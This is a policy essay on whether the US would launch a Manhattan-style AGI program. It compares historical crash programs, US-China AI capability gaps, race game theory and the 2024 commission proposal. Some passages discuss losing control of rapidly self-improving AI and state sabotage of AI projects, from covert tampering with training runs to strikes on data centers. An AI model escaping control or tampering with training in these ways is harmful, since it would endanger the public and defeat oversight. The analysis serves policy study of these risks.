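The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. The White House was less alarmed than the public. Officials had wanted a legal precedent for flying satellites over other countries, so that the United States could later launch ones that took photographs. Sputnik had just set that precedent, and no country had made a diplomatic protest. *NASA's Origins & the Dawn of the Space Age* records that a Pentagon official and Eisenhower agreed within days that the Russians had unintentionally helped the United States.

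On October 9, Eisenhower told reporters that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air" and that it posed no additional threat. Critics in Congress and the press called him complacent, and the editor of *Aviation Week* attacked decisions made by a clique "in an ivory tower or on a golf course." Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the launch proved that the Soviets could deliver hydrogen bombs across oceans. But *Response to Sputnik* describes the mood as concern and apprehension, and calls "hysteria" too strong a word.

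Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, saw both a national problem and an opportunity for himself and his party. An aide later said that Johnson began planning an investigation on the night of Sputnik's launch. His hearings opened on November 25 and included 73 witnesses. The head of Vanguard, the Navy's satellite project, testified that he could have beaten Sputnik if anyone had answered his 1955 request for higher priority. Johnson mocked a Pentagon witness's claim that American rocket programs had not sped up since October because they had no need to.

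Eisenhower had done a little. On October 8, 1957, he asked for an Army rocket to be readied for a satellite launch, but the order took a month to reach the Army's rocket center in Alabama. By then Sputnik II was in orbit. On November 7 he made James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, his science adviser. A Vanguard rocket rose about a yard and exploded on December 6. The Army's Explorer I reached orbit on January 31, 1958.

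That success encouraged people who wanted a crash program to hit the Moon with a probe. Eisenhower told Republican leaders on February 4 that he would rather have a good Redstone, an Army missile, than hit the Moon, since "we didn't have any enemies on the moon." But he conceded that work could go ahead if an existing rocket could do the job. The Pentagon established its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) on February 7, four months after Sputnik.

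The civilian agency took longer because people disagreed about who should run it. Some members of Congress favored the Atomic Energy Commission, and others a new department of science. Killian and his colleagues preferred to enlarge the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), an aviation research body founded four decades earlier. Eisenhower approved this on March 5 and sent the plan to Congress on April 2. Sputnik III, which weighed over a ton, gave the bill's supporters another argument in May, and both houses passed versions in June. NASA describes the last obstacle as a dispute over a policy board that Eisenhower thought would usurp his authority. Johnson suggested that the president chair the board. Eisenhower signed the law on July 29. On September 2 he signed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and the teaching of science and languages.

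NASA opened on October 1 with 8,240 employees, 8,000 of whom came from NACA. It opened within a year of Sputnik largely because NACA already existed. One expert advising the White House had rejected a wholly new agency, arguing that it would take too long to set up. Eisenhower had also approved an American satellite plan before Sputnik, in May 1955, and *50 Years Ago* lists separate space programs already running in the Army, Navy and Air Force.

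### Why one took years and the other months

Doubt about whether an atomic bomb would work held up the bomb program for more than two years. In 1939, even sympathetic officials had only a theory and a letter of warning to go on. Sputnik proved in one night that satellites worked, and anyone with a radio could confirm it. The government was also better organized to respond in 1957. Sachs could get Roosevelt's attention for a morning, but no agency was ready to turn that attention into a program until Bush created one. After Sputnik, Johnson had a subcommittee with staff and the power to call witnesses, and Killian soon had an office in the White House.

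Part of the difference is size. NASA's first budget was about $340 million in an economy of roughly $480 billion, or 0.07 percent of GDP, less than a fifth of the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment* reports that the wider response included tripling the National Science Foundation's funding in a year. But Eisenhower refused the one proposal that resembled a new Manhattan Project. The Manhattan-scale effort that followed Sputnik was Apollo, which came more than three and a half years later, so Sputnik does not show that a rival's success produces such an effort within months.

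### Apollo, Warp Speed and Strategic Computing

Apollo had the shortest lag of any large American program in the table. Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space on April 12, 1961, and the American-backed invasion of Cuba collapsed a week later. In March, Kennedy had declined to fund NASA's plans for a crewed Moon spacecraft. On April 20, he asked Johnson, now vice president, for a space goal that the United States could win. He proposed the Moon landing to Congress on May 25, six weeks after Gagarin's flight. He could move that quickly because the government already had NASA, which was created in response to Sputnik and had studied lunar flight since before he took office.

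Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop and buy COVID-19 vaccines, had the same advantage. Companies already had experimental vaccine methods, and a federal agency was already paying firms to prepare for epidemics. The government declared a public health emergency on January 31, 2020, and announced the program on May 15, and large trials began in July. But the companies kept ownership of their vaccines, so Warp Speed is a better model for a fast subsidy or purchase than for the state-led project defined earlier.

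Japan's Fifth Generation project is the precedent closest in subject to AGI, and it drew the slowest response of the post-1945 cases. At a Tokyo conference in October 1981, Japanese officials presented their plan to build computers that could reason. The Pentagon's research agency published its Strategic Computing plan two years later and spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade. No president made it a national priority. The threat was commercial, and it was easy to doubt because Japan had nothing yet to demonstrate.

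### The alarms that led nowhere

Every row of the table ends in a program because of selection bias. Historians studying crash programs choose cases in which one began. The table would look the same whether governments launched eight programs after ten comparable alarms or after 200. It is therefore some evidence of how long a launch takes, given that one happens, but not of how likely a launch is.

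The bias also affects the lags. A government that has done nothing three years after a shock might still act in the fourth, but until it does, there is no start date to record, so long lags are left out more often than short ones. Historians also choose the trigger after seeing the result, and few people would remember the Einstein letter if the bomb had failed.

Fission is a rare case in which we can also study the countries that did not mount a crash program, because physicists in several countries learned of it at about the same time. Gosling describes what happened in each. Germany occupied France in 1940. Britain had the best early theory but lacked the resources for a full program while fighting for survival, so it joined the American one. German scientists worked on fission throughout the war without a coherent government strategy, and Japan built cyclotrons but could not keep the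 work a priority as supplies ran short. Of the six countries, including the Soviet Union, only the United States mounted a full-scale program during the war. Germany is the most informative case because it had the discovery, the physicists and a wartime government, yet did not mount such a program.

A crash program can also be announced quickly and then fall short, as happened after the 1973 oil embargo. Richard Nixon announced Project Independence on November 7, about three weeks after Arab producers cut off supplies. He invoked both Apollo and the Manhattan Project and promised that the country would be able to meet its own energy needs by 1980. By the table's standard, this was an exceptionally fast top-level decision. But the country missed the target by a wide margin, and Stine's comparison of the three efforts puts federal energy research at its peak at 0.1 percent of GDP, a quarter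 of the Manhattan share. More recently, commentators called DeepSeek's release a Sputnik moment, and no crash program has followed so far. Such comparisons are easy to make, so funding is a much better sign of a crash program.

### Three years is a long time in AI

Decisions in the table came from two weeks to almost four years after the trigger. The quick ones relied on an existing organization and usually an already drafted plan, which fits Kingdon's view that solutions tend to exist before the problems they are applied to. A visible demonstration by a rival also helped in most of the quick cases. Programs that needed new factories took much longer to reach full operation. The three nuclear programs took about 38 months to reach a working reactor or a test, counting from the MAUD report, Hiroshima and Truman's announcement respectively. The exact match is a coincidence, but three years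 is a plausible minimum for building an industry almost from scratch.

AI has been changing faster than that. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In May the UK AI Security Institute, using the stricter standard of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, got a little over four months. For a rough comparison with the launch lags:

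growth during the lag = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If task length doubled every four months, it would double in the time Truman took to decide and grow eightfold in the year it took to open NASA. With a doubling time of 89 days, it would grow by factors of about 2.6 and 17 over the same periods. Over 38 months, even the slower rate gives a factor of more than 700, but this extrapolation should not be treated as a forecast. METR already considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

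The frontier labs already have data centers, chips and trained staff that a government AGI program could use. A program that took control of those resources could plausibly reach full operation in months, as Warp Speed did. One that started from almost nothing, as Groves did, and built its own equivalent of Oak Ridge would probably need years, and would risk finishing long after the private labs had moved on.

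## How does evidence of a rival's progress start a state program?

Governments rarely know how far a rival has got with a secret weapon. They must interpret hints, such as a halt in uranium sales or a missile test. If officials think that coming second would be intolerable, they tend to act on the worst interpretation the evidence allows. The rival then sees a new program, cannot tell whether it is defensive, and reasons the same way. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, and their responses may leave all of them in more danger than before.

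Such a government needs very little evidence. Let p be the chance that the rival gets there first if nothing is done, L the loss from coming second, and C the cost of a program that would prevent it:

start the program if p × L > C

Three years of an AGI program at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would cost about $390 billion. If officials valued the loss at one year of American GDP, or $32.5 trillion, they would start the program at any probability p above 1.2 percent. No intelligence agency can reliably tell a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent one. But the rule leaves out the rival's response and the danger of the technology itself, and critics of an AGI race base their case on both.

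Evidence of a rival's progress is harder to interpret when the technology is AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that tests of AI's abilities are imprecise and that AI cannot be counted as planes or missiles can. Even missiles were hard to count in the 1950s. Two governments could look at the same facts about AI and disagree about who was ahead.

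### Two races against weaker rivals

Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt ended by hinting at a German bomb program. It said that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official worked at the Berlin institute where physicists were studying uranium. Both facts were true and consistent with a bomb program. In May 1942, James Conant argued for pursuing every method of making bomb fuel in parallel, because a three-month delay might be fatal if the weapon could decide the war.

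In the same winter that Roosevelt approved production, the German Army concluded that fission would not yield a weapon in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues carried on with small reactor experiments but never achieved a sustained chain reaction. By one common estimate, Germany spent about $2 million in total, a thousandth of what the United States spent. The Manhattan Project continued even after Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 showing how little the Germans had done.

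The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, but it rested on a mistaken reading of Germany's progress. The bomb that Americans built in response alarmed the Soviet Union into starting a crash program of its own.

The missile gap is a clearer example of inaccurate estimates. After Sputnik, American intelligence had to estimate how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would soon have, but U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. Nikita Khrushchev, meanwhile, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

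| Date of national intelligence estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1958 to mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Capacity for 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Usual count today, for 1961 | About 4 |

The 1958 figures were estimates of how many missiles Soviet industry could build, but politicians repeated them as forecasts. In June 1961 Air Force intelligence, whose service wanted more missiles of its own, estimated that the Soviets had about 120, while the Army and Navy thought they had only a few. Satellite photographs resolved the disagreement that summer.

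John F. Kennedy had campaigned on a missile gap with the Soviet Union, but his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that it did not exist. The next month Kennedy still asked Congress for more missile submarines and double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. By about 1970, roughly a decade after Americans first feared a gap, the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based missiles.

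These cases show that correcting an overestimate of a rival may not stop a program, because by then it has money, staff and other justifications. Governments sometimes underestimate their rivals too. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, and the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

### How close are Chinese models?

Much more is public about Chinese AI than was ever public about Soviet missiles, because Chinese companies release their models and anyone can test them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses scores from Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro through benchmarks in several fields. The UK AI Security Institute tested only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using two Chinese open-weight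 models (ones whose parameters anyone can download). The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports DeepSeek's own claims.

| Source | What it measures | Chinese model | Distance behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Human votes, March 2026 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | 39 points |
| CAISI | Benchmarks in several fields, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
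| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Long simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek, reported by CFR | Reasoning and multi-step tasks | DeepSeek V4 | 3 to 6 months |

Stanford HAI expresses the 39 points as a lead of 2.7 percent and concludes that the gap has "effectively closed." The percentage means little, because Arena scores work like chess ratings and have no natural zero. Converting them to a win rate is more useful:

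1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100, so most users would barely notice the difference. The scores may also partly reflect how well companies have adapted their models to the site. The lags in months come mostly from harder tasks, where the gap can be large even when everyday answers are similar. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a model seven months behind can complete tasks only about 30 percent as long as the leader's.

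The sources disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on hacking. CFR suggests that it may be widening overall, because American firms use their own AI to speed up development. Each lag measures how old an American model was when a Chinese model matched it, so it does not show how long matching the newest model will take. AISI found some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two American models from April 2026, and warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will replicate those jumps. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, performed significantly below the most recent frontier models.

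Chinese companies are probably four to eight months behind American companies on demanding AI tasks. That is close enough to worry an American official, but the tests behind this estimate cover only models that outsiders can use, so they would not include a secret model in either country.

### Is Beijing running a project?

We can't tell from these numbers who directs the work. DeepSeek, Moonshot, ByteDance and Zhipu are companies, and they could match American firms without a state-led project, just as American labs lead the world without one. A strong Chinese model is therefore not by itself evidence of a Chinese state project, though people often treat it that way.

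Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear, at least from its public statements and behavior, to be bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American-associated actors created and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from policies designed to beat China. The congressional commission took the race for granted in 2024 when it called for a program "dedicated to racing to" AGI.

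Alternatively, Beijing may have had good reasons to keep quiet. A government in second place gains nothing by announcing a project that might provoke the leader into starting a bigger one, and the Soviet atomic test that surprised the United States in 1949 shows how well a state can hide one. Chinese officials could also wait until the country's companies were close to AGI and then take over their chips and staff. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 news report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

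Both readings predict roughly what outsiders see now, so silence from Beijing is only weak evidence for the first. The release of strong models for anyone to download is somewhat stronger evidence, since a government that considered them decisive weapons would probably not allow it. But giving away the second-best models also hurts American companies that sell the best ones, so this evidence is ambiguous too. The public record points to a competitive Chinese industry but does not establish a state AGI project. That could change quickly, because China may feel compelled to race if Americans convince themselves that it is already racing.

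### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two assumptions behind the claim that the United States needs to race to superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments are rational, concerned above all with survival, and well enough informed to see what is at stake. Without these assumptions, either the United States could tolerate coming second or no rival would be trying to come first. Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument and try to show that they make a race self-defeating.

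If superintelligence could neutralize a nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would regard an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack its data centers or chip plants before the project finished, and the United States probably could not hide such large facilities. A rival that did not understand what superintelligence could do would leave the project alone, but then the United States would have no reason to race. A rival that expected to win might also choose not to attack, but only in a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

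A decisive advantage probably requires extremely fast improvement, perhaps from AI systems that automate AI research, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. Methods for controlling AI are least likely to keep up when it improves that fast, and losing control would be most dangerous with a system able to defeat every army.

A controlled superintelligence would still give the few people in charge of it an overwhelming advantage over the rest of their country. Katzke and Futerman argue that a project built quickly, in secret and without public input would endanger the democracy it was meant to defend. This is a serious objection to a state project, but it applies at least as strongly to a private lab, because nobody elected its executives.

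They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing regardless of what the other does. The table gives their illustrative payoffs, arranged to fit their argument, with the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
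| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let q be the chance that China holds back. The United States does better by holding back if:

10q > 2q + 1(1 − q), which gives q > 1/9

With these payoffs, an 11 percent chance of Chinese restraint would be enough to justify American restraint, so an agreement could work even if inspectors missed a good deal. But this result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for winning alone. If officials valued winning alone at 9, they would need to be more than 50 percent confident that China would hold back. Above 10, racing is the better choice whatever China does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. An official who trusts American engineers and institutions could easily choose a number that high.

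An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much depends on intelligence about the rival. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which it considers equally disastrous. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. But if the true chance that China would build it were 5 percent, the United States should hold back. Overestimating that chance fourfold, an error proportionally no larger than those of the missile gap, would be enough to start the race.

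*The Manhattan Trap* makes a stronger case that a race would be unwise than that one is unlikely. Truman pursued the hydrogen bomb despite expert advice against it. The paper also does not rule out other kinds of competition, such as subsidizing chips or spreading AI through the economy without trying to win a monopoly on superintelligence.

### Would rivals sabotage it?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang reach a similar conclusion by reasoning about deterrence. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain an AI monopoly, others would disable its project before it succeeded. Those countries could begin with spying and covert tampering with training, move on to open cyberattacks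 on cooling or power systems, and finally bomb the data centers.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an American Manhattan Project would be an unusually good target. They imagine a desert compound that satellites could easily see, filled with leading researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. Putting the data centers underground could make construction take three to five times as long and would raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. They also fear that officials afraid of losing an AI race might accept a chance of disaster above 10 percent. By comparison, Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three in a million chance of igniting the atmosphere before the first atomic test.

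Sabotage requires a rival that believes in the danger, can find the right target and is willing to risk retaliation. Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of these conditions hold. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless computing. But they think an attack becomes more likely once a rival's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites mixed precedents. The Stuxnet computer worm was designed to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but China tested a bomb in 1964.

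The threat also applies to private projects. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several corporate efforts to build superintelligence as "AI Manhattan Projects" already underway, and a Chinese planner would have little reason to spare a data center just because a company owned it. If Chinese agents did sabotage a private training run, the government would face demands to guard the labs, and perhaps to take them over. Deterrence might therefore discourage a state project for years, but if it failed, the resulting sabotage could help start one.

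### The case for securing a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely because AI is dangerous. In his view, a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to slow down for extra safety work at the critical moment, and can negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. A country that is only just ahead can do neither. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a related case that year for a coalition of democracies with military superiority in AI.

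The argument works well against anyone who assumes that American restraint would make China stop. But it depends on the size of the lead, which the measurements above put at four to eight months. If the United States spent seven months of it on safety, it could easily end up level with China. Spies could shorten the lead further, since even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would use it that way.

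A state project might lengthen the American lead. The best available reason to think so is Berg and Ho's estimate that pooling American chips would bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year, which is longer than any of the measured gaps. China could respond by pooling its own chips. It would have fewer of them, but the American project would give it a much clearer reason to start a state project than any it has now.

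## What became of the 2024 call for an AGI Manhattan Project?

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI before China. Two years later, Congress has neither established nor funded such a program.

Congress created the commission in October 2000, while debating China's entry to the World Trade Organization, to monitor how trade with China affected national security. Party leaders in the House and Senate appoint its 12 members. It can hold hearings and make recommendations, but it cannot launch a program or order an agency to act. Commissioners Michael Kuiken, who proposed the AGI program, and Leland Miller described its work in ChinaTalk's interview *The China Commission's Report*. Kuiken says that members of Congress spend their days on the "alligators closest to the boat,"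 while the commission looks further ahead.

### What the commission asked for

The commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved, listed the AGI program first among its 32 recommendations. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and to provide the money. It also wanted the defense secretary to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest US defense priority.

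In Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, written the week the report came out, the policy analyst Dean Ball explained that the DX rating would put the government first in line for every chip Nvidia sold, and for computing capacity, finished models and electrical transformers. It would not let the government seize private property, but Ball thought it came close to command-and-control powers over anything officials considered necessary for AGI. However, DX orders take precedence over all other orders but rank equally with one another, so the more of the AI industry the rating covered, the less any single order would gain from it.

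The commission defined the goal poorly. It described AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equaled people would meet the first part of that definition but not the second, so officials could not be sure when the program had succeeded.

Kuiken told Axios (*U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025) that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the design to the executive branch. He argued that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also been contracts with industry. Contractors did do most of the work in both programs, but the government decided what to build and kept the result. The commission's word "acquiring" suggests that the government would obtain the finished model, but the commission did not specify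 who would decide when training started and stopped. A law based on its wording could therefore either meet or fail the two-part test for a state-led project.

The budget was also undecided. Ball imagined that the government might spend hundreds of billions of dollars over a few years. In May 2025, Kuiken estimated $10 billion to $30 billion over a period of years, according to The Washington Times (2025). His upper figure is close to what the atomic bomb program cost in today's prices, but the economy is now far larger. Spread over five years, $30 billion would be $6 billion a year, less than a twentieth of the $130 billion needed to match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. On Kuiken's estimate, then, the program's spending would not have been Manhattan-scale. The program could have qualified only if the DX rating gave the government similar control over chips and power.

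### How good was the evidence?

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). His commission's report contains very little to support this. Ball looked through its nearly 800 pages and found AGI and the Manhattan Project mentioned only in the recommendation. The passage read to him like an insertion, perhaps meant to test how people would react.

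The report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), describes a large Chinese AI effort that was behind the American one. The United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. Industry insiders thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and the chairman of Alibaba said at least two years. About 50 Chinese companies were developing models. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, complained that there were too many and that they wasted computing power. A government running a Manhattan Project would presumably have merged some of these efforts.

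The chapter has better evidence of state direction in infrastructure. By June 2024 the Chinese government had invested about $6.2 billion in a plan to build data centers in the country's west, where land and power are cheap, and other investors had added more than $28 billion. Officials also aimed to raise national computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. A country might well do this to prepare for building AGI, or because it expected its factories and hospitals to use a lot of ordinary AI. The chapter also shows China reacting to American advances, above all when Google's AlphaGo beat the top Chinese Go player in May 2017. Two months later, Beijing published a national AI strategy that aimed to lead the world in the technology by 2030.

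The commission received classified briefings and can put findings in a classified annex, so it may have had evidence it couldn't publish. But Kuiken did not cite such evidence in defending the proposal. He said he had told his fellow commissioners to assume China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to find that China had pulled ahead. In May 2025 he said he assumed China's best work was "behind the curtain."

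This is a serious argument if coming second would be bad enough, and DeepSeek's release in January 2025 suggested that Kuiken was right to expect surprises. But nobody can disprove an assumption of hidden progress, and it would justify the same program whatever China was doing.

Work by the commission's staff has since made Helberg's claim harder to defend. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) explains that the Chinese term usually translated as "artificial general intelligence" means broadly capable AI in official documents and does not imply human-level ability. She describes a strategy of spreading cheap, open models through the economy and improving them with data from factories and robots. In 2025 four American companies invested at least $350 billion in AI capital, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate for China was $98 billion. The American model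 trained with the most computing power that year, xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Luong leaves open whether Beijing prefers its strategy or adopted it because it lacks chips. If a lack of chips is the reason, China might start racing toward AGI once it has enough of them.

### Where the proposal went

The recommendation came too late for that year's defense authorization act, the law that sets military policy, because negotiators published the act's final text less than three weeks later. On December 17, 2024, a bipartisan House task force released a 273-page report on AI (discussed in Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*). The task force did not adopt the AGI program, but it had probably finished most of its work before the commission reported.

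In February 2025 commissioners were still taking their report to lawmakers and officials, while Congress focused on a budget bill. When that bill became law in July, it gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data and AI models for research, but it did not fund an AGI program.

The White House published its AI Action Plan the same month. The plan called for lighter regulation, faster permits for data centers and more exports of American AI, but it did not propose an AGI project. Its nearest equivalent to a DX rating was a proposal for agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to computing power in a national emergency. Ball, who had criticized the commission's idea in detail, had joined the White House by then and helped draft the plan.

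Also in July, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Kuiken had wanted contracts with leading AI companies, but these paid for applying AI to military tasks, and together they came to at most $800 million, less than a tenth of his lowest estimate for an AGI program.

Congress finally addressed AGI in the defense authorization act signed in December 2025. It told the Pentagon to form a steering committee to study the most advanced AI, including AGI, and to prepare policy for it. This mandate falls far short of a program to build AGI.

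By then the commission itself was emphasizing other ideas. Kuiken and Miller promoted its 2025 report mainly by arguing for a single agency to handle export controls and sanctions, and the AGI program was not among the report's leading recommendations. In April 2026, the commissioners held a hearing on a strategy for "data dominance" (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026, transcript). That subject is much closer to Luong's account of Chinese AI than to a race for one decisive machine.

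Congress doesn't generally ignore the commission. The table compares the AGI program with three other recommendations from the commission's 2024 top ten.

| 2024 recommendation | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Create and fund an AGI program | Congress had done neither |
| End duty-free entry for online purchases under $800 | A July 2025 law repealed it from 2027, and the president suspended it sooner |
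| Control American investment in sensitive Chinese technology | The December 2025 defense act put controls into law |
| Repeal China's permanent normal trade status | No repeal had passed |

Four cases chosen for comparison cannot show how often the commission's recommendations are adopted, and even a full count would be hard to interpret. For example, members of Congress and two administrations were already working on investment controls, so the commission may deserve little credit for them. Kuiken, who is not a neutral judge of his commission's influence, says that a bill to keep certain Chinese biotechnology companies out of federal contracts began as a commission idea. Congress passed a version of that bill in the same defense act.

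The two successful proposals in the table had draft bills, agencies to run them and years of debate behind them. The AGI program was described in two bullet points, with no agency or budget, and Martina and Tong noted that the commission offered no specific investment strategies. In Kingdon's terms it was a poor example of a ready proposal, because officials who wanted to adopt it would still have had to design nearly all of it.

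The idea may still revive after two years of inaction. In 2018 and 2019, Kuiken was working on what became the CHIPS and Science Act, against resistance from industry. Congress passed it only in 2022, after a pandemic chip shortage had made the problem obvious. Jordan Schneider, who conducted the ChinaTalk interview, gave a less encouraging example. Analysts had warned for years that China might restrict rare earth exports, but after it did so in 2025, he saw little new money or reorganization in Washington. Miller replied that the episode had at least made officials take supply chains seriously. If the AGI proposal follows the path of the CHIPS Act, it will need both a shock and a much more detailed bill.

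### Is the Genesis Mission a Manhattan Project?

President Trump himself compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition when he signed the order launching it on November 24, 2025. To speed up science, the Energy Department is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and automated laboratories in a single platform, and use it to train AI models for research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one.

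The energy secretary, Chris Wright, runs the mission, and the president's science adviser coordinates it with other agencies. The order provided no money, since only Congress can appropriate it. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced more than $320 million in related investments, some of which may overlap with the $150 million from July. The $320 million is about 0.25 percent of what a Manhattan-scale effort would spend in its peak year. Also in December, 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, agreed to work with the department.

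Whether Genesis passes the two-part test depends on which models we mean. When a national laboratory trains a model to design new alloys, the government decides when the work starts and stops, and it keeps the result. So Genesis is a state-led project to build scientific AI. But the companies that joined still decide when to train their own frontier models, and the government gets access to some of those models but not the right to deploy them as it sees fit. As an AGI project, Genesis therefore fails both conditions, and it is also far too small.

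Genesis could still make a Manhattan-scale AGI project easier to start, as the existing aviation agency made NASA easier to start. It gives the Energy Department a computing platform, a management team and working relationships with the frontier labs. A president who wanted an AGI program quickly could expand it, but the government would still have to take control of the labs' own models, which is the hardest step.

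### Does the nuclear analogy mislead?

Gibbons (2026) reports in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that Wright had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" as early as February 2025. She argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons has displaced dozens of others, including electricity and the Industrial Revolution, and is misdirecting policy.

Ball had made a related objection two years earlier. He pointed out that armies depend on electricity and computers, but nobody thinks of either as a weapon, and a Manhattan Project for electricity would have made little sense. If AGI is a general-purpose technology like these, its military value will come from thousands of separate uses, and a secret program to build one device would be a poor way to find them. Ball also doubted in 2024 that companies would need data centers costing $100 billion. That doubt now looks mistaken, since four companies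 plan to spend more than $700 billion in a single year. But their spending makes it harder to say what the government would add, which Ball also asked.

The historian Adam Tooze objects to the comparison because AI is privately owned. In a Financial Times column that Al Bayan published in Arabic, he argues that the White House invoked the Manhattan Project to make Genesis sound both urgent and reassuring. The original project was a model of state-led industrial policy and began an age of government-funded university science, a system that the Trump administration opposes. AI came out of Silicon Valley after research spending had moved from the public sector to private companies, and Wall Street now finances much of the race to AGI. The main figures are businesspeople with enormous conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for slower development, people immediately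 suspected them of protecting their market position.

Tooze is right that the wartime project is a bad description of how companies build AI today. Supporters of an AGI project could accept everything he says about ownership and reply that they want to change private control. They use the analogy mostly to demand the priority and speed that the bomb program had. Helberg argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. Kuiken told critics who feared starting an arms race that one was already under way, and that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. Randall Schriver, the other commissioner in the Axios interview, worried more about complacency than about weak regulation.

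These replies address the charge that a program would be unnecessary, but not Ball's point about general-purpose technology or the danger, central to "The Manhattan Trap," that an American program would provoke the race it was meant to win. Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" and said the country would have to confront them, but did not say how.

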